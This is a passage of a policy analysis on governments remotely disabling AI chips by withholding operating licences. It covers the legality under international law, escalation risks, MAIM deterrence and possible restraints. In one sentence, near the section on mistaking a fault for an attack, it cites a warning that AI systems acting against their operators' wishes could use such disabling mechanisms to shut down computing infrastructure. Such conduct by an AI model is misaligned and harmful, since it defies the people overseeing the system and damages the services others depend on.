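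It is also unclear which trade rules would govern a licence renewal. The chip has already left the exporting country and the renewal is only a digital message, so a WTO panel might treat the renewal as a service. The WTO's agreement on services has a security exception similar to the one in its agreement on goods.

### Licences lapse in a trade dispute

Suppose a state restricts its exports of rare earths, and the authority refuses to renew the licences for that state's 100,000 chips until the state lifts the restriction. Companies lose money and online services slow down, but nobody is hurt. Very few governments would call this a use of force.

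The authority can argue that it has only ended a trade relationship, which the court allowed even when the United States banned all trade with Nicaragua. The buyer can reply that it is entitled to choose its own policy on rare earths, and that the authority is blocking the use of chips the buyer already owns until it changes that policy. Blocking the use of those chips looks more like coercion than refusing to sell new ones does.

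The authority probably has the stronger case under general international law, because governments use economic pressure so often. Its position under trade treaties is weaker. A WTO member that thinks another's export restriction breaks the rules is supposed to bring a case before retaliating, and an ordinary commercial dispute is hard to call an international emergency. The main open question is whether the court's ruling on embargoes extends to equipment the buyer already owns.

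### Licences lapse in a military crisis and hospitals lose service

A state masses troops on its neighbour's border, and the authority stops issuing licences for the state's AI chips. Three days later the chips' reserve runs out. Hospitals lose the software that reads scans and monitors patients, and several people die.

The state could argue that the deaths make the disabling a use of force. The Congressional Research Service reports that in 2012 Harold Koh, then the State Department's legal adviser, said cyber activities that "proximately result in death, injury, or significant destruction" would probably count as a use of force. The authority could foresee the deaths and could have kept licensing hospital chips. Under Ireland's position, the damage to critical services could also make the disabling a use of force.

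The authority would reply that it did nothing to the hospitals. The government knew that licences could lapse, and it had three days to move medical work to other chips. Because the government didn't do so, the deaths are a less direct result of the authority's decision. The authority also can't tell what work an isolated chip is doing, so the state could have registered military chips as medical ones.

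That last argument is weak if the hospitals need few chips. If 2,000 of the state's 100,000 chips would keep them running, the authority could license only those 2,000. Even if the army took them all, 98% of the state's chips would still be disabled. Refusing to license the 2,000 would make the loss of life look avoidable and damage any claim that the disabling was proportionate.

If the state then invaded its neighbour and the neighbour asked for help, the authority could rely on collective self-defence, which permits even force if it is necessary and proportionate. The authority's position before an invasion is less certain because the court expressly gave no view on how states may respond to an imminent attack.

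If the authority's government joined the war, the laws of war would apply to its conduct. Japan's published position gives loss of function at medical institutions as an example of an attack. On that view, commanders would have to weigh the expected harm to patients against the military value of stopping the chips. Under the narrower reading, they might not have to if the chips stopped without damage and nobody could reasonably expect injuries. However, deaths in hospitals are easy to foresee. Both readings leave open whether withholding a licence counts as an operation.

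### A hidden mechanism stops the chips without warning

Suppose the authority triggers an undisclosed mechanism in the chips during a period of tension. Its best legal argument resembles one by the lawyers Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen, whose abstract appears in barnoldlaw's *Sabotage* (2023). They write that cyber sabotage could slow China's AI development without amounting to force, and perhaps without being unlawful intervention. If the chips halt and their owners blame a manufacturing defect, the authority has caused no physical damage and has not pressed the state to make any particular choice.

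The target has strong answers. It did not agree to the mechanism, did not know about it and had no chance to protect its hospitals. Under Thailand's view of sovereignty, the operation would be wrongful even if it was not a use of force. The target could also point to the mining of Nicaragua's ports, where the court found that failing to warn ships was a separate breach from laying the mines. That comparison is loose unless civilian safety depends on the chips, because mines can kill anyone who encounters them.

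If the mechanism burned out the chips, the claim that the authority had used force would be much stronger. Destroying 100,000 chips worth $30,000 each would cause $3 billion of physical damage. An opinion article in The National puts the Stuxnet malware that damaged Iranian centrifuges in the same category as an armed attack. This is one commentator's judgment, and Stuxnet damaged machines that were enriching uranium. Still, destroying thousands of chips would be more comparable to Stuxnet than leaving them idle would be.

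The authority would find it hard to justify remote disabling as a countermeasure. It would have planted the mechanism before the target did anything wrong, and the target could not have complied with a demand it never received. Urgency might excuse the lack of notice once a crisis had begun, but it would not explain why the seller had hidden the mechanism for years.

Secrecy would also weaken the legal argument of an authority that let chips expire instead of sending a command to disable them. If a hidden timer stopped the chips after two years, their owners would never have known that they needed a renewal, so the authority could not compare withholding it with ending an ordinary trade relationship.

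This is the most likely of the three cases to be unlawful, but lawyers could disagree about whether the authority had violated sovereignty, intervened or used force. The classification would affect how the target could lawfully respond, because only an armed attack would give it a right to use force in self-defence. The target would also have to prove who triggered the mechanism, which could take longer than the crisis.

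## How disabling a state's chips could escalate a crisis

A state could respond to losing its chips with anything from a protest to war, whether or not the revocation was lawful. The authority has to predict that response before it withholds licences, and the state has to judge whether the authority would actually withhold them.

### Using the threat weakens it

A threat works best when the authority never has to carry it out. Chavez gives the example of MBaer, a Swiss bank that the US Treasury proposed cutting off from the American financial system in February 2026. The next day MBaer dropped its appeal against a Swiss order revoking its banking licence, and it went into liquidation. The Treasury never finalised the measure. But MBaer could not retaliate or operate without dollars, whereas a state with thousands of AI chips may have substitutes for the disabled chips and ways to retaliate.

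Once the authority has stopped a state's chips, it can no longer threaten to stop them, and the state has a strong reason to find another supplier. The authority can still offer to restart the chips, but this offer loses value as the state finds substitutes. Chavez argues that every visible cut-off also gives America's partners another reason to replace American technology, and that some will turn to China's.

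The authority therefore gains by revoking only if

*B* > *R* + *F*

Here *B* is the benefit of denying the state its chips, *R* the expected cost of retaliation and *F* the future leverage the authority loses.

Suppose each month of denial is worth 10 to the authority. The state has a 50% chance of retaliating in a way that costs the authority 100, so *R* is 50, and the lost leverage is worth 40. Revocation then pays only if the state goes without the chips for more than nine months:

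| How long the state goes without the chips | Benefit (*B*) | Cost (*R* + *F*) | Net result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 months | 60 | 90 | −30 |
| 12 months | 120 | 90 | +30 |

Both durations are plausible for China if enough of its imported chips had locks.

The state can make the same calculation in advance. Suppose it would gain 50 by defying the authority and lose 200 if it went without the chips for a year. It should give way if it thinks the chance of revocation is above 25%. If it builds up enough substitutes to halve both the duration and the loss, it should give way only if that chance is above 50%. Substitutes also lower that chance, because the authority would now lose by revoking. The state may therefore defy the authority, expecting it not to revoke, even though six months without the chips would hurt.

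The authority might revoke the chips even if doing so leaves it worse off, to convince other states that it will follow through on its threats. This makes sense only if those states will keep buying its chips afterwards.

Kellerman argues in *This Chip will Self-Destruct* that America's coercive power over chips depends on its firms' dominance of chip design and would fade if China built alternatives. An authority that expects to lose this power within a few years gives up little future leverage by using it now. Revocation could therefore become more likely shortly before a rival's chip industry catches up.

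### Retaliation through minerals and trade

The United States and China retaliated against each other's trade restrictions several times in 2025. On 2 April the United States announced large new tariffs. Two days later China began requiring export licences for seven rare-earth metals and for magnets made with them. China makes most of the world's rare-earth magnets, and some foreign carmakers soon had to halt production for lack of them. In late May, while accusing China of holding back rare earths, the United States issued the order that withheld chip-design software from China. By early July, both sides had agreed to ease their restrictions.

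A similar exchange followed in the autumn. On 29 September the US Commerce Department extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms it had already blacklisted. On 9 October China announced much wider rare-earth controls, which also covered some goods made abroad with Chinese materials. President Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff. After the two countries' leaders met on 30 October, each side suspended its latest export controls for a year.

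China retaliated within days in April, in a market where American buyers had few other suppliers. An authority that disabled China's chips would probably face similar retaliation. Both exchanges ended in negotiations, which is some evidence that economic retaliation doesn't have to escalate further. But neither government had disabled equipment the other already owned, and neither exchange took place during a military crisis.

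The exchanges also show that a state can sometimes carry out a threat and still make it again later. China restricted rare earths in April and could still threaten the United States with them in October, because new mines and refineries take years to build. The United States did begin to reduce its dependence, and in July its Defense Department agreed to buy a stake in MP Materials, an American rare-earth producer. An authority could likewise threaten a state more than once if the state needed years to replace its chips. In the formula, *F* is smaller when substitutes take longer to arrive.

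### Acting before the licences run out

If chips hold a ten-day reserve of licences and the authority announces that it will sign no more, the state's generals know when any military software that runs on those chips will stop working. They may prefer to fight before then.

Suppose a government values peace with its chips running at 65, a war fought now at 60, and peace without its chips at 50. It has no reason to attack until the authority stops issuing licences. It would then prefer war, at 60, to peace without its chips, at 50.

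*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* observes that great powers threatened by other shifts in power have sometimes launched preventive wars. Aarne and Petrie worry that a state with strong armed forces but weakening AI may feel pressure to use its military advantage while it lasts.

The pressure to escalate depends on how much of the state's military work needs revocable chips. China could move that work to its own chips, so a deadline would put little pressure on its generals. A state that imports all its chips would feel far more pressure, though it may also be too weak to start a war. The most dangerous case is probably a state with strong armed forces that rely heavily on imported chips.

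### Mistaking a fault for an attack

An outage and a revocation look the same from inside the data centre, because in both cases the next licence fails to arrive. The state's interpretation will depend on what it already expected.

Suppose that, once every five years on average, the licensing service fails for longer than the chips' reserve lasts. The chance of such a failure in any month is about 1.7%. In a quiet month, the state might put the chance of a deliberate revocation at 0.1%. If its licences stopped arriving, it should then think a fault about 94% likely. In a crisis, it might put the chance of revocation at 10%. If its licences stopped arriving then, it should be about 87% sure that the authority had deliberately cut them off, and it would be wrong roughly one time in eight.

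The state could check whether other countries' licences had arrived, since a general fault would affect them too. That wouldn't help if the fault affected only the state's own connection to the licensing service. The authority could deny responsibility, but it would also do so if it were hiding a revocation.

A third party could also disable the chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) warns that malicious actors, or even AI systems acting against their operators' wishes, could use a remote-disabling mechanism to shut down computing infrastructure. A third country that wanted two rivals to fight could block one rival's licences and let it blame the other.

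Harm to civilians would make any of these mistakes harder to correct. If patients had died because hospital software stopped, the state's leaders would struggle to accept an apology, even if they privately believed a fault was the cause. Deaths after a deliberate revocation would also make it harder for them to meet the authority's demands, because the public would see any concession as surrender.

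#### Attacks on the signing system

The authority's signing offices would become targets in a crisis. Petrie recommends keeping the signing keys in certified security hardware and tightly controlling access to every site that holds a copy.

A state that relied on locked chips would want to steal the key rather than destroy it, since destroying every copy would permanently disable its own chips. A state that had unlocked its chips, or had enough chips of its own, might prefer to destroy the key. If the authority's allies used chips that depended on the same key, destroying it would stop their chips while the attacker's kept running. The authority could limit the damage by giving each region a separate key, but it would then have more keys to protect.

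The signing offices would probably be in the authority's own country. Bombing them would be an attack on its homeland, so a hostile state would be more likely to hack them first. Even a hack could widen the conflict if the resulting shutdown hit countries outside the dispute.

### Milder than bombing, and reversible

An authority that believes a rival's AI project threatens its survival but can't revoke the rival's chips may resort to worse measures, such as hacking or bombing the data centre or sabotaging its power supply. Withholding licences requires no agents or missiles on the rival's territory and leaves the building and its staff unharmed. If the authority has misjudged the project, it can restart the chips by issuing new licences, whereas bombing could kill staff and cause damage that is harder to repair.

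Being able to restart the chips also helps in negotiations. The authority can offer to license half of them when inspectors arrive and the rest when the inspection ends. A government that has destroyed a data centre can't make a comparable offer.

These are good reasons to prefer revocation to bombing, but an authority might also revoke chips in disputes where it would never have considered bombing. If each revocation carried a 1% risk of war, ten of them would together be almost as risky as a single air strike with a 10% risk. Revocation might also come before an air strike instead of replacing it. If the state unlocked the chips and kept them running, the authority would have revealed its intentions and might feel it had to do something more forceful.

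### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that any major power would try to stop a rival from gaining overwhelming power through superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly every mental task. A state that feared a rival's project would threaten to sabotage it, and this threat could deter both sides from racing ahead. They call this situation mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction in nuclear strategy.

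In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defend the idea of deterring rivals' AI projects by threatening sabotage. They expect states to make such threats whether or not anyone recommends it, and want governments to make them more predictable. Their suggestions include agreeing on which AI activities would provoke sabotage, starting with mild measures, and letting rivals verify what is happening in data centres. They consider fully autonomous AI research the clearest case for deterrence, because AI systems could then improve their successors very quickly.

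#### Objections that revocation might answer

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, question whether the threat of sabotage would deter anyone. They argue that a state would lose roughly as much by stopping its AI project as it would if the project were sabotaged. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat could still push a state towards less dangerous methods or make it spend money on protection.

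Revocation is a better response because the state loses much less by complying than by refusing. If it gives up one training run, the authority can keep licensing its chips for other work, but if it refuses, it loses the use of them all. This holds only if the authority can tell whether the state has really stopped.

Licences don't show what an isolated chip is doing, so the authority would have to find that out some other way. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, says a key assumption of the approach is that other states can detect dangerous progress and stop it in time. Its author, David Abecassis, also argues that autonomous AI research could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, while Hendrycks and Khoja cite projections of months to years. If Abecassis is right, even a ten-day reserve of licences might give the state enough time to develop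 superintelligence.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that MAIM works only if the important decision-makers already believe in it, and there is always a chance that one of them hasn't heard of it. It also predicts that any such deterrence would be temporary, because hardware and algorithms keep improving. Locks on chips would become less effective for the same reason, since a state can do more each year with chips that have no lock. The paper acknowledges that an unrestrained race would also raise the risk of escalation.

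#### Who can stop whose chips

Under MAIM, each side can sabotage the other's project, but revocation is usually one-sided because only the government that controls the signing key can use it. If American companies supplied locked chips to China, Washington could stop a Chinese training run, but Beijing could not stop an American one by the same means.

A state that has fallen behind is the most likely to fear a rival's superintelligence. If its chips run only with licences from the leader, the leader can stop its project peacefully, but it can stop the leader's project only by hacking, sabotage or force. It then has more reason to attack early, while its licences are still valid. Revocation controlled by the leader alone would probably make this situation less stable, though it would give the leader a milder way to stop a state that is behind.

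Aarne and Petrie describe an arrangement in which each bloc of states could disable much of the others' computing power through operating licences. They call this a "less explosive" variant of MAIM. They don't expect the blocs to use this power regularly, but it would give a bloc that had fallen behind the leverage to demand that the leader slow down or share its technology.

Suppose every licence needs signatures from two blocs. If the first refuses to sign for the second's chips, the second can refuse in return, so neither gains much by acting first. The second bloc can retaliate even after all its AI chips have stopped, because issuing licences takes only its signing key and a few ordinary computers. If the first bloc destroyed that key, it could no longer get the second signature its own chips need.

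This balance fails if one bloc has many more chips without locks. If each bloc has a million chips, but 300,000 of the first bloc's chips and 100,000 of the second's have no lock, the first would have three times as much computing power after a mutual shutdown. The blocs would need to count each other's old chips that lack locks before relying on this balance. It would also fail if one bloc secretly learned to unlock its chips or stole the other's signing key.

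### Restraints and what they give up

An authority could make escalation less likely by limiting its own power, but each limit also makes revocation less effective.

#### Long notice

Chavez proposes that Washington give allies and trusted partners notice of a cut-off and a chance to fix the problem, with a faster procedure for emergencies. Washington would also have to name the legal authority it was using, so that nobody could mistake the cut-off for a company's decision. The government has allowed time for adjustment before, when it let Kaspersky, a Russian security company, keep sending updates to American users for a time after it banned the company's products.

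A promise to give notice before disabling chips depends on the government keeping it, and Chavez points out that a new administration can cancel an executive order overnight. A reserve of licences already on the chips is more reliable because the authority cannot take it back.

The trade-off is that a longer reserve delays the effect of withholding licences. Suppose a state begins a 100-day training run. With a three-day reserve, the authority can prevent the run from finishing by withholding licences at any time in the first 97 days. With a 30-day reserve, it has to act in the first 70. The state can also use the extra 27 days to find substitutes, or to work on unlocking its chips while they still run.

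#### Partial limits

The authority could refuse to license a tenth of the chips in the first week and another tenth each week after that. Each refusal would show that the authority was serious, and it could still threaten to refuse licenses for the remaining chips. Chavez similarly recommends slowing a service down before cutting it off. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that mild early measures can show a rival what the other side won't accept.

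But after three weeks the state would still have 70% of its chips, and it would use them for the work it cared about most. If the authority wanted to stop a military project that needed only 5% of those chips, small cuts would not affect the project. They would mainly disrupt companies and the public, and the government would know to prepare for more.

#### Exemptions for essential services

Chavez wants AI systems that partners use for essential public services, such as health care, to keep running even during a full cut-off. Aarne and Petrie's proposed basic mode would serve a similar purpose by still allowing small clusters and approved jobs on chips with expired firmware. They compare this mode to a bill of rights, but expect it to be very hard to build into early versions.

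The authority would lose most of its control over approved models that the state had already trained or received. An approved model that summarises medical records could also summarise intelligence reports. The authority would keep more control over training, which usually needs large clusters, but this control may also weaken. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) cites DeepMind research that trained models across separate sites using about a hundredth of the connection speed previously needed. A state could link many exempt clusters in this way unless the chips could detect it.

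#### Rules and signatures shared among states

Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a worldwide "pause button" to prevent AI training runs above an agreed size. A national regulator or treaty body would issue operating licences and could normally renew them automatically, but could refuse if, for example, someone had moved the chip to a prohibited country. A published rule that applied to everyone would be less provocative than a decision by one government during a crisis. But an authority bound by such a rule could not stop a state's chips for an unrelated reason, such as troops massing on a border.

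*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a related bargain, in which members of a chip agreement would export large numbers of advanced chips only to states that complied with an international agency's safeguards. A state would then know in advance what could cut off its supply of new chips, though the export rule alone would not disable the chips it already had.

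Al Ramiah and colleagues also suggest requiring several parties to approve the release of a trained model. Under Aarne and Petrie's rule for operating licences, any one of several major states can keep a chip running. This makes hasty or selfish revocation much less likely, but it has the same effect on justified revocation.

Suppose five states share the power to sign licences, and each independently has an 80% chance of supporting a particular revocation. If a licence needs one signature, all five states must refuse to sign to stop the chips, and the chance of that is 33%. If a licence needs three signatures, three refusals are enough, and the chance rises to 94%. Allies tend to make similar decisions, so the real difference would probably be smaller.

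Sharing the decision also means that a state wanting to punish everyone who refused to sign would have to take on several governments at once. Before the decision, though, it could concentrate on the one most open to pressure. If one signature is enough to keep the chips running, the state needs to sway only that government, perhaps by offering it cheap oil or threatening to stop buying its exports.
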